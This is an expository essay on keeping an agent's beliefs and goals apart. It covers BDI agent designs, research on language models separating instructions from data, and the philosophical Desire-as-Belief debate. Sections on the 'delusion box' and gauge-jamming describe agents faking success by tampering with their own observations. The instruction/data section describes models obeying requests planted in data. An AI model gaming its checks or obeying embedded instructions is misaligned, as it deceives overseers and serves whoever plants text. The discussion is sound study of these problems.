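Finally, an agent can keep a goal when its plan fails, whereas the thirsty agent could lose its goal when the shop ran out of soda. A KGP agent stores its goals as trees. The root of each tree is something the agent wants for its own sake or in response to an event, and the leaves are the current plan for achieving it. If the airline does not sell tickets to Denver online, the agent can discard that branch and look for a travel agency, because "have a ticket" is still at the root. The same businessman needs a US visa, and the application requires an address in the country, so his agent plans to book a hotel. If the hotel is full, the agent needs another address but can keep the rest of the visa plan.

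These are arguments from design, and each has a drawback. The more records an agent keeps, the more it has to keep consistent, and a tree of goals can depend on a belief that the agent has since given up. Agiollo and Omicini warn against the opposite trend, in which developers treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary once a learned system performs well. They think this may do no harm in a small system but undermines the engineering of larger ones, though they do not measure the harm.

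### An agent that changes its own records

Separate stores do not prevent every confusion between goals and beliefs, because a goal may be about the agent's own beliefs. The agent in the fire example has to eliminate every threat in time. If its designer tests for success by looking for the sentence "the threat is eliminated" in the agent's record, the agent can pass the test by putting out the fire or, more easily, by writing the sentence.

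Even if the designer allows only observations to change the record, an agent that can interfere with its own sensors could still get the sentence it wants into the record. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case, an imagined "delusion box" in the agent's surroundings that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others it chooses.

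Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents that could use a box to write their own observations. One seeks reward signals, one seeks observations that satisfy a goal, one seeks to predict its observations correctly, and one seeks knowledge of its surroundings. Ring and Orseau argue that all except the knowledge-seeker would use the box, because it can supply rewarding, goal-satisfying or predictable observations. The knowledge-seeker has no use for it, since observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world. The argument is mathematical and assumes agents with unlimited computing power, so it shows what these goals favour but not how often a real system would behave this way.

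In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard replied that the goal should be about the world as the agent models it. The agent first infers the state of the world from its observations, then evaluates that inferred state instead of the observations. Suppose an agent has to keep a water tank full. It gains 10 points for success, loses 2 for opening the valve, and loses 1 for jamming the gauge at "full".

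| Option | Predicted tank | Predicted gauge | Value if the goal is about the gauge | Value if the goal is about the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | Full | Full | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Jam the gauge | Empty | Full | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

An agent whose goal is about the gauge's reading will jam the gauge, while an agent whose goal is about the tank itself will open the valve. The second agent must judge each option by what it now believes the option would do to the tank. If it instead judged options by what it would believe about the tank afterwards, and it expected the jammed gauge to fool it, it too would prefer jamming the gauge.

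This reply requires the agent's model of the world to represent the tank and the gauge as different things. If the gauge has always been right, the agent's observations fit "keep the tank full" and "keep the gauge at full" equally well, so somebody has to specify which part of the learned model the goal is about. Hibbard accepts that such a specification builds in assumptions about the environment and would not work in every environment. The agent can still be mistaken about the tank, but it no longer has a reason to deceive itself.

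### Stores around a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When it runs an agent, it usually receives the user's instructions, facts about the task and the results of earlier actions as one stream of text.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older knowledge-based systems, which have separate operations for telling the system a fact and asking it a question. If someone tells such a system that rain is due in Craiova, it adds the sentence to its records and can use it whenever anyone asks whether to take an umbrella. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its stored knowledge does not change, so the next user gets the old name. Retraining could change it, but is expensive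 and less precise than editing one sentence. An agent built on a language model therefore needs somewhere else to keep lasting beliefs that it can revise.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) uses the BDI scheme to organise such agents. Beliefs are the agent's memory and record of the world, desires are its goals and constraints, and intentions are its current plans and queued calls to other programs. The language model can propose beliefs and plans, but other parts of the system determine which ones the agent adopts. In one example, an agent diagnoses an overheating electric vehicle. The language model proposes a cause and a simulation to test it, and the agent reduces the vehicle's power only after separate checks. Nowaczyk argues that this design makes failures easier to contain and trace, but gives no measurements.

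Separate records can also help people find out why an agent did something. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that a description of an agent should answer, such as which beliefs motivated a desire and which desire an intention fulfils. A transcript of everything the agent read and wrote might contain the answers, but someone would have to extract them.

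Some researchers have started to build these designs. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent written in AgentSpeak, a BDI language. Its beliefs include the location of the code and the status of its current task. It breaks the goal of completing a project into subgoals such as developing a feature and testing it. If a reported bug turns out not to be one, the agent drops the goal of fixing it, and if a plan fails, it tries another. One of its plans queries the language model about whether a task is feasible, so the agent still relies partly on information inside the model, which nobody can correct by editing a sentence. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the agent but left its evaluation to future work.

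In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the performance of an agent that keeps a record with four parts: the current state of the world, the task objective, what it still needs to learn, and what it still needs to achieve. They call the whole record a "belief", although it contains a goal. A second component checks each update for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed.

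The agent also uses the record to notice when it is stuck. Over a recent stretch of steps, it calculates a health score

H = 1 − max(P_E, P_A) × max(S, R).

P_E is the share of the agent's initial knowledge gaps that stayed open throughout, and P_A is the same share for things it had to achieve. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant state of the world repeats. If P_E = 0.25, P_A = 0.75, S = 0.8 and R = 0.5, then H = 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. If H is too low, the agent compares the two kinds of gap. It must look for new evidence if it is stuck mainly on something to learn, or change the world if it is stuck mainly on something to achieve. An agent that did not record the two kinds of gap separately could not use this comparison to choose a remedy.

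Luo and colleagues tested the agent with three language models on four sets of tasks, two on carrying out instructions and two on diagnosis. It had the best overall result on every set with every model. Its largest relative gains over the strongest alternative were about 23% on household tasks and 38% on one of the diagnosis sets. But tests without some parts of the system showed that the consistency checks and the recovery step were also important, so the gains support the design as a whole but do not show how much came from keeping goals and facts separate.

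*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates guidance about how to make progress from rules about which actions are possible. The agent first tried 50 training tasks. Its successes became outlines of the stages of a task, and its failures became small programs that block impossible actions. The researchers discarded any rule that would have blocked an action that had worked.

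The agent outperformed existing ones on household, shopping and crafting tasks. Wen and colleagues removed each memory in turn and found that the outlines mainly helped the agent advance through a task, while the rules mainly reduced invalid actions. This is experimental evidence that the two memories serve different functions. They match goals and beliefs only roughly, though, because an outline of what worked before is partly a belief about how to succeed. The memories also differ in form, since the agent retrieves outlines by similarity of meaning but runs the rules as code.

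*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests separate stores more directly, using a program that predicts from part of an agent's route which of 24 places the agent is heading for. The program has one slot for the agent's beliefs and another for its desires. Removing the desire slot made the predictions much worse, but removing the belief slot made hardly any difference. The agents believed at most five of the places to be closed, so their beliefs rarely affected where they went.

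Without the belief slot, however, the program could not predict what an agent would do if it believed a particular place was closed, because there was no stored belief to change. In the full program, changing the slot's contents changed the predicted destination. The benefit of a separate store may therefore not appear in ordinary accuracy scores. The experiment tested a program that predicts agents, so it does not show that an agent acts better if it stores its own beliefs separately.

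### Telling instructions from data

Even an agent that stores goals and beliefs separately usually copies both into a single text for the language model to read. The model must then follow the instructions in that text and treat the rest as material to work on, which researchers call data. Data are not quite the same as beliefs, since a model can summarise a letter without accepting its claims. But if the letter contains a request to its recipient, the model should still not adopt that request as its own goal.

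Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat a language model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short task x, called a probe, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average difference between the outputs in the two cases:

average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

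where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. If g simply joined its two inputs together and ignored where each part came from, the score would be zero.

Zverev and colleagues cannot calculate this score directly, so they use probes with easily recognised answers. In one example, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product, and the probe is the question of what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the language model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction, and 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation score is the share of the 800 that it did not answer in the data, which is 200/800, or 25%. Its utility score is the share of all probes that it answered in the instruction, which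 is 80%.

The test has 9,160 items. Without special measures, the nine language models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation. The highest score belonged to a small one, Gemma-2B, which answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were in the instruction. A high separation score can therefore partly reflect a limited ability to do two tasks at once. The researchers also tried three remedies, with these average results for the seven language models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

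| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Explaining in the prompt which part to follow | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Adding text found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | about 96% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly solved the problem but made the language models less useful. An explanation in the prompt raised GPT-4's separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and also improved its utility. But Zverev and colleagues had used GPT-4 to generate much of the test, which may have given it an advantage. All nine language models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

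The researchers suspected that a real solution would require a change in architecture. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried one in *ASIDE*. A language model represents each word or part of a word by a list of numbers, which is normally the same whether the word is in an instruction or in data. ASIDE leaves the numbers for instructions unchanged and rotates those for data by 90 degrees. It turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation labels every word of data from the start, much as the fox's rule was labelled "Goal".

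The researchers trained ordinary and modified versions of six language models on the same examples, which were not designed to teach separation. The ordinary versions also had markers and a prompt to show which text was instructions and which was data. ASIDE still raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and utility stayed about the same in most cases. An earlier method, which adds learned numbers to the data instead of rotating it, did not consistently help.

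A further experiment shows that the rotation itself makes a difference. When the researchers gave probes in the data the unrotated numbers used for instructions, the language model carried out almost twice as many probes. However, ASIDE requires instructions to be identified in advance. That is easy for an email program, where the contents of emails are always data, but harder in a conversation where one message may contain both instructions and data.

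An ordinary language model develops some separation between instructions and users' texts on its own. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B for 300 instructions and 300 texts from users. A measure of the difference between them rose from about 0.61 at the input to about 0.91 at layer 8, then fell at each later layer tested. The two therefore seem most distinct partway through the model and less distinct near the output. But instructions and users' texts tend to differ in content and wording, which may account for some of the difference. ASIDE, by contrast, kept the two easier to tell apart in the later layers than any other version its developers tested.

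A newer test checks for the opposite mistake, where a language model treats the user's own words as data. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks. In each, a user asks for changes to a pasted text, then adds a casual remark below the pasted text that asks for nothing and should not appear in the edited version. In one case, the user mentioned barely sleeping, and the model began a sentence of the edited text with "After a sleepless night".

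All 20 language models made this mistake, with error rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly help any of them, but putting markers around the pasted text helped 19. The table gives the error rates for the three models that Panthi and colleagues class as frontier models.

| Language model | No markers | Markers | Markers and an instruction to leave out text outside them | No markers, and a remark that suits the text |
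|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 64.3% |

The last column covers remarks that resemble the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below some code. The high error rates suggest that language models without markers rely partly on how a sentence reads to decide whether it belongs to the pasted text. As the office door example showed, content alone cannot determine whether a sentence is a belief or a goal, and here it did not reliably identify the speaker either.

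A program can add markers only if it has a record of where each piece of text came from. Panthi and colleagues note that one version of the programming assistant Claude Code now marks longer pastes for this reason, but 100 of their 300 examples would be too short for it to mark. An agent with separate stores has a record of the source of every sentence it copies into a prompt, so it could mark them all. The editing experiment suggests this would help, but it does not measure how often an agent would still mistake a marked fact for a goal.

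## Whether wanting can be a kind of believing

A designer can give an artificial agent separate stores for beliefs and goals, but a person's desires might still be a special kind of belief. Perhaps wanting something is just believing that it would be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued against this idea in *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), but he began with a case that seems to support it. Your department is choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. Your belief seems to have moved you to act against your desires.

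Lewis, a Humean, held that action needs a desire as well as a belief. He replied that some desires are "cold", so you can want to hire the best philosopher without feeling any enthusiasm for it. An opponent can accept this and ask what the cold desire adds to the belief. If judging something good is a belief, and a rational person wants things to the extent that she judges them good, then the strength of her desire may just be how confident she is that the thing is good.

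This idea also appeals to people who do not oppose Hume. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, mentions expressivists, who hold that calling something good expresses a desire for it. They too would expect the "belief" that it is good to match the desire. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that the belief could be about the person's own desires. A rational person might want something to exactly the degree that she believes it would satisfy her considered desires.

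### The thesis and what it assumes

Lewis put the idea into the terms of Jeffrey's decision theory. In Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1999), a reprint of a 1996 paper, he reads Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions as a claim about numbers: our actions serve our values according to our credences. Let C(A) be an agent's credence in A and V(A) its desirability for her. Let A°, pronounced "A halo", be the proposition that A is good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that for any proposition A and any rational agent,

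V(A) = C(A°).

If your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job is 0.8, the desirability of Meane getting it is 0.8 for you. Since credences lie between 0 and 1, desirabilities must too. This somewhat limits the scale for desirabilities, and the same preferences can in any case fit more than one pair of credences and desirabilities.

In this simple version, a thing is either good or not, and the credence measures how sure the agent is that it is good. The thesis applies only to rational agents, so a smoker who craves a cigarette she thinks would be bad for her is not a counterexample. The thesis also requires A° to stay the same while the agent's credences change. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) traces Lewis's result to this requirement.

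### Lewis's proof

The 1996 proof needs two further assumptions. One is conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that after learning E, an agent's credence in X becomes her old credence in X given E, written C(X | E). The other is Invariance, the assumption that learning A does not change the desirability of A.

The example of the visitor to Professor Smith's office shows why Invariance is plausible. The visitor assigned a value of 10 to Smith's being in and 0 to his being away, and the desirability of an open door was 8. If he then sees that the door is open, his credence that Smith is in rises to 0.8, and the desirability of an open door is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, which is still 8. Learning that the door is open rules out the cases in which it is shut, but those cases never counted towards the desirability of its being open.

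The thesis and the two assumptions together lead to a surprising conclusion:

1. Before the agent learns A, the thesis gives V(A) = C(A°).
2. After she learns A, her credence in A° is C(A° | A), so by the thesis the new desirability of A is C(A° | A).
3. By Invariance, the old and new desirabilities of A are equal.
4. Therefore C(A° | A) = C(A°).

Step 4 means that A and A° are probabilistically independent, so learning that A is true never gives the agent evidence about whether A is good. An agent's credences might start out that way, but ordinary news can make A and A° dependent.

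Suppose a voter is unsure whether Meane will get the job and whether the appointment would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. A colleague she trusts then tells her that if Meane doesn't get the job, the department will have missed a good appointment. This rules out only the combination in which Meane doesn't get the job and the appointment wouldn't have been good, so her credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3.

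| Meane gets the job (A) | It would be good (A°) | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, her credence in A° is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Her credence in A° given A is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4), which is also 1/2, so A and A° are independent. After the news, her credence in A° is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, but her credence in A° given A is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3), which is still 1/2. By the thesis, the desirability of Meane's getting the job is now 2/3 and would drop to 1/2 if she learned that Meane had got it, which would violate Invariance.

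Hájek and Pettit note that requiring only that desirability and credence be nearly equal would not help, because the two can differ greatly. If the voter had started with independent credences of 0.1 in A and in A°, the same news would have raised her credence in A° to about 0.53 but left her credence in A° given A at 0.1.

There are exceptions, such as an agent who is already certain which combination is true. As the title of Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi's *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) indicates, an agent can satisfy the thesis by already having settled opinions or by not caring how things turn out. Neither case would help someone explain ordinary desires.

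Williams doubts another part of the proof, the assumption that a rational agent could learn any proposition and nothing else. Perhaps purely factual information always changes a person's judgements about what is good. But the colleague's remark seems an ordinary thing to be told, so anyone who rejects the assumption needs to explain what else the voter must learn from the remark, or how else she should respond.

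### The same conflict without numbers

In 1988, John Collins published a version of the argument that applies to all-or-nothing beliefs and desires. In the qualitative form of the thesis, a rational agent wants A exactly when she believes that A is good. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Collins showed that this form is inconsistent with plausible constraints on belief revision.

An example using the AGM conditions shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a voter has no opinion about whether Meane will get the job or whether that would be good. She then learns that the hiring committee never makes a bad appointment. She still has no opinion about whether it would be good for Meane to get the job, because the committee may turn Meane down. So, according to the thesis, she does not want Meane to get it.

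If she now learns that Meane got the job, the AGM conditions require her to believe that the appointment is good, and by the thesis she wants it. But according to an all-or-nothing version of Invariance, learning that A is true cannot create a desire for A.

This example also makes Invariance look less plausible. The voter trusts the committee, so its choice is evidence that Meane was the right person, and it seems reasonable for her to welcome the appointment more once she hears of it. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) argue more generally that when A is evidence about whether A is good, there is no reason to expect an agent's evaluation of A to stay the same after she learns that A is true.

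### Desires for what is already certain

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the decision theory that Lewis used. It is no news at all that Smith is either in or away, so Jeffrey gives every sentence that has to be true the same fixed desirability, conventionally 0. If T is such a sentence, his averaging formula gives

V(T) = C(B) × V(B) + C(not B) × V(not B).

As C(B) approaches 1, the last term approaches 0 and V(B) approaches V(T). So when the agent becomes certain of B, the desirability of B is neutral, whatever it was before.

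To apply this to the visitor, we subtract his average from the original values of 10 and 0. At first his credence that Smith is in is 0.5, so the average is 5. The table shows what happens as he becomes more confident, perhaps because he hears a voice in the office.

| Credence that Smith is in | Desirability of "Smith is in" | Desirability of "Smith is away" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
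| 0.9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 − 9 = −9 |
| 0.99 | 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 | 0 − 9.9 = −9.9 |

Once someone is certain that Smith is in, the desirability of "Smith is in" is 0. Similarly, Bradley and Stefánsson observe that someone who is almost sure to survive the day would not be excited to learn that she will, but would be devastated to learn that she won't. Economists often measure a desire by what a person would give up to make something true, and nobody would give up much for something she already has. The GOAL programming language similarly prevents an agent from having a goal that it believes it has achieved.

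A defender of Lewis could reply that the visitor's preferences have not changed. The two outcomes still differ by 10 in every row, and only the zero point has moved. If we keep the original values of 10 and 0 and let the value of empty news vary, Invariance holds and Lewis's proof works. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this option but think it departs from the standard interpretation of Jeffrey's theory. So the proof depends on whether "desirability" measures how welcome news would be or how good the outcome is.

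Using the value of news blocks the proof, but it does not make the simple thesis more plausible. If everything the agent becomes certain of has the same neutral desirability, the thesis implies that she is equally confident that each of these things is good. If the visitor learned that Smith was in, he would be as confident that this was good as he would have been that Smith's absence was good, had he learned that Smith was away. But the visitor wants to see Smith, and learning that Smith is in gives him no reason to doubt that this is good.

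### Lewis's defence of Invariance

Lewis argued that anyone who accepts the thesis should accept Invariance too. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain it, he considered possibilities so specific that they settle everything relevant, including what would be good. An agent can value such a possibility without consulting her own opinions about goodness, because the possibility already settles that question. In Lewis's example, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to be in terrible pain forever. He says that this would be good, although he gives it a negligible credence. If an agent's values for fully specific possibilities never change, then Invariance also holds for less specific propositions, since their values are averages of the values of those possibilities.

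Bradley and Stefánsson object that a possibility of this kind would have to settle whether it would itself be good, with that fact about its own goodness counted as part of it. A person who believes that rain tomorrow would be good doesn't need a further proposition about whether it would be good that rain would be good, or a series of such propositions ending in one that evaluates itself.

Bradley and List add an example about evaluating the standards themselves. A decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump will prefer a world where jumping counts for more in judging how good an athlete is. If he learns that he will do well in the 100 metres after all, he might prefer a world where sprinting counts for more. So how much he values a complete possibility can depend on what he believes, even though each possibility specifies both the results and how to judge them. Lewis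 could answer that the decathlete is thinking about his own reputation, and that a full description of each possibility would include how much this mattered.

### Causal decision theory

Some philosophers have tried to save the thesis by changing the decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, not by what it is a sign of, so it gives the visitor no reason to open Smith's door himself. On this measure, learning A can change the value of A, and Lewis's original proof does not work. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) recommends this as one way out. It also suggests that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express the anti-Humean view.

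Williams argues that causal decision theory does not easily avoid the argument. He considers agents who know the objective chances and use them to judge what would happen if A were true. For these agents, the thesis implies that A and A° are independent in the objective chances. If the chances can change in the same way as the voter's credences did, this independence fails too. One formulation of causal decision theory does avoid the argument, but Williams objects to it for other reasons.

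### Two friends overboard

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's proof, but they also reject the simple thesis, for a reason independent of Invariance. Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that Ann's survival would be good, and equally sure about Bob's. You also think it would be about twice as desirable for both to survive as for only one.

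According to the thesis, if your credence that Ann's survival would be good is 0.9, then its desirability is also 0.9. If a second person's survival is equally desirable, the desirability of both surviving should be about 1.8. But under the thesis this number is also a credence, and no credence can be greater than 1.

To keep the thesis, you would have to lower your credence that Ann's survival would be good to 0.5 or less. With six friends in the water, all equally dear to you, your credence that any particular friend's survival would be good could be no more than 1/6.

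You could instead deny that two survivors are twice as desirable as one. But if your credence that the outcome is good were 0.9 for one survivor and 0.95 for two, the second friend's survival would hardly matter to you, yet you would still take large risks to reach Bob after pulling Ann out. Calling one outcome twice as desirable as another might also seem meaningless, since the zero point of a desirability scale is usually arbitrary. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the simple thesis fixes the scale, with the certainly bad at 0 and the certainly good at 1. On that scale, saving both friends is twice as desirable as saving only Ann if you are indifferent between saving only Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

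The example also counts against the causal form of the simple thesis. It shows that being very sure something is good is different from thinking it very good. Lewis treated the two-valued notion of goodness as a simplification and also argued against a version with many degrees, but Bradley and Stefánsson note that this argument again assumed Invariance. A thesis with degrees of goodness therefore avoids both their counterexample and, on their reading, Lewis's proof.

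### Goodness that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it keeps A° fixed while the agent's credences change. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", so that what it picks out depends on who is using it and on that person's state of mind. After the colleague's remark, the voter would use "it would be good for Meane to get the job" to express a different proposition. Her credence in the old proposition has risen to 2/3, but her credence in the new one may still match her desire.

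Lewis had anticipated this move and called it too easy. For almost any degree of desirability, the agent has an equal credence in some proposition, but that proposition need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several ethical theories already treat terms like "good" as indexical. On one theory, "this is good" means "I approve of this". On some consequentialist theories, the right action is the one the agent can expect to have the best results, so what is right for her changes with her credences.

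A familiar difficulty is that if calling an appointment good only reports an attitude, Ann and Bob are not disagreeing about any fact when she says it is good and he says it is not. Hájek and Pettit think the two could still have something to discuss if both assume that people's minds work alike, because a difference in approval would then be a sign that one of them had made a mistake. This explains why they would keep talking, but their statements still would not contradict each other.

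A more serious problem is that degrees of belief and desire can differ. Someone can be quite sure that she approves of a new carpet and yet want it only slightly. Bradley and Stefánsson make the same point with their example of Ann and Bob, which also refutes Hájek and Pettit's version because that version still has only one degree of goodness.

### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if the agent's beliefs about facts are independent of her beliefs about values. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state. The agent's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative state. They apply the thesis only to purely factual propositions, such as "Meane gets the job", and treat "it is good that Meane gets the job" as purely evaluative.

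The voter's original credences fit this pattern, because each 1/4 in the table is 1/2 × 1/2. As long as she learns only facts, such as who got the job, her credence in A° stays at 1/2, and so does the desirability of A. The colleague's remark, however, rules out one combination of fact and value, so Bradley and List exclude such news from this construction.

That exclusion is a real limit, since people often learn what is good from what happens. The voter who trusts the committee, for example, takes its decision as evidence about Meane's merits. Bradley and List accept that the separation may not always be possible. Where it isn't, they would give up Invariance to keep the thesis, and a Humean would do the reverse. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

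### From credence to expectation

Another option is to replace the credence in A° with a credence that is already conditional on A. Huw Price proposed this in 1989:

V(A) = C(A° | A).

For the voter, this number is 1/2 before and after the colleague's remark, and learning A would not change it. According to *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell 2017), Lewis replied that Price's formula amounts to a thesis he called Desire by Necessity, V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If G is the same for everyone, rational people with the same credences must want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this view, but he did not think it was the kind of anti-Humeanism at issue.

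Campbell argues that even the original thesis implies something similar. He uses H for the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. H is trivially good, so by the thesis H has desirability 1 and its negation has desirability 0. From this he derives C(A°) = C(H | A), where H can differ from person to person. A credence conditional on A does not change when the agent learns A, so Lewis's independence condition would hold automatically.

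But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no single proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could use this result to argue that A° does not exist, but considers the result controversial. If Lewis was right, the strength of a desire could still depend entirely on the agent's credences, but it would reflect a relation between them rather than her credence in any one proposition.

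Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a similar thesis with degrees of goodness. A rational person wants something to the degree that she expects good from it. If G1, G2 and so on are the propositions that the world is good to degree 1, 2 and so on, then

V(A) = 1 × C(G1 | A) + 2 × C(G2 | A) + …

In the sailing example, suppose the world is good to degree 0 if neither friend survives, 1 if one does and 2 if both do. If Ann survives, there is a 0.1 chance that Bob does too, so the desirability of her survival is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The desirability of both surviving is 2. You can now be certain that Ann's survival would be good and still have a much stronger desire for both to survive.

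Broome holds that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this thesis. They would still disagree about what makes one world better than another. For a Humean, that ultimately depends on what people desire, so the thesis does not reduce desire to belief unless something other than desire determines which worlds are better.

Bradley and Stefánsson find that Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's averaging formula once we sort worlds by how good they are. This seems to bring back a contradiction, because learning A does not change any credence that is already conditional on A, so Broome's formula appears to imply Invariance, which Jeffrey's theory rules out. They respond by letting a world's degree of goodness change as the agent learns more. While the visitor is evenly unsure whether Smith is in, a world with Smith in is good to degree 5 for him. Once he is certain that Smith is in, the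 same world is good to degree 0, but the order of the worlds from better to worse stays the same. They use the same idea to defend a version of Desire-as-Belief with many degrees, since Lewis's result of 1976 also assumes that the content of the propositions stays fixed.

This makes the equations consistent, but it may explain belief in terms of desire, while someone who wants to reduce desire to belief needs the reverse. If "good to degree 5" just picks out the worlds whose desirability is 5 for the agent, we need to know her desires before we know what she believes. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that her beliefs about what is good could determine her desires. Their equations allow this, but they equally allow her desires to determine what counts as good.

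*A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three other conditions, all of which Nissan-Rozen considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases. Someone who accepts the derivation from Jeffrey's formula would have to reject one of those three conditions or the assumption that we can sort worlds by goodness in the way Broome requires. So the reduction still lacks a secure formula, even when it uses an expectation of goodness.

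### A link between two states, or one state

All these proofs concern whether a rational agent's desires and her beliefs about what is good must match in a fixed way. Such a match would not show that they are the same state. A rational person's credences in rain and in no rain always add up to 1, yet they are two different credences. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Michael Smith, who accepts that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. He could therefore accept the Desire-as-Belief thesis and still hold, as a Humean, that the belief by itself does not motivate anyone.

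A mismatch is stronger evidence. If a desire for A were a credence in a fixed proposition A°, the two could never differ, because they would be the same state. So if Invariance is true of desirability, Lewis's proof rules out that identity. If someone holds only that an ideal person's desires agree with her judgements, the proof instead implies, as Williams notes, that she may achieve this agreement at one time but could lose it as soon as she learned something new.

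Desires could still be identical to beliefs of some other kind. Some philosophers hold that wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. The credence of such a belief need not equal the strength of the desire. For example, a person can be certain that she has a slight reason to read a novel, yet want to read it only slightly. Decision theory describes the roles that belief and desire play in explaining action, but as Williams points out, it leaves open whether a single state could play both.

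## States that do both jobs, and behaviour that does not tell the two apart

Some animal signals seem to play the roles of both belief and goal. When a vervet monkey gives its leopard alarm call, other vervets usually run up trees immediately. The call indicates that a leopard is near, as a belief would, and gets the monkeys to climb, as a goal would. Even where beliefs and goals are separate states, they produce behaviour together, so an observer may be able to explain the same behaviour by several combinations of the two.

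### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named states that do both jobs after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. One of her examples is the call a hen gives when she finds food. It has the descriptive content that there is food here now, and the directive content "come here and eat". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to action, without the chick first forming a belief about food, recalling that it wants to eat, and working out what to do. The chicks therefore go wherever the hen finds food.

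Millikan explains directive and descriptive content by biological function, roughly the effect that has kept things of that kind in existence. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users into making something true. It is descriptive if its users can perform their own functions in the normal way only when something is true. The hen's call persists because it brings chicks to food, which it can do only if the food is there.

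The call differs from a belief joined to a desire because a chick can respond to it without inference. An animal needs some power of inference to use a pure belief, which must be combined with a goal, or a pure goal, which must be combined with facts. The hungry fox can use her belief about crows to get cheese for herself or for her cubs, whereas the chick can do only one thing with the call. Because states like the call need no inference, Millikan expects them to have evolved first, and beliefs and desires to have developed from them later. If so, the division between beliefs and goals is a feature of some minds and not of representation in general.

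The honeybee's dance is a less clear case. It indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. But a bee that has previously found a large body of water at the indicated place does not go. The bee seems to check the dance against a map in its head, which makes the dance look more like a report. Millikan still counts the dance as both a report and an instruction, because she assumes that a bee only ever uses a mark for nectar on its map to fly there.

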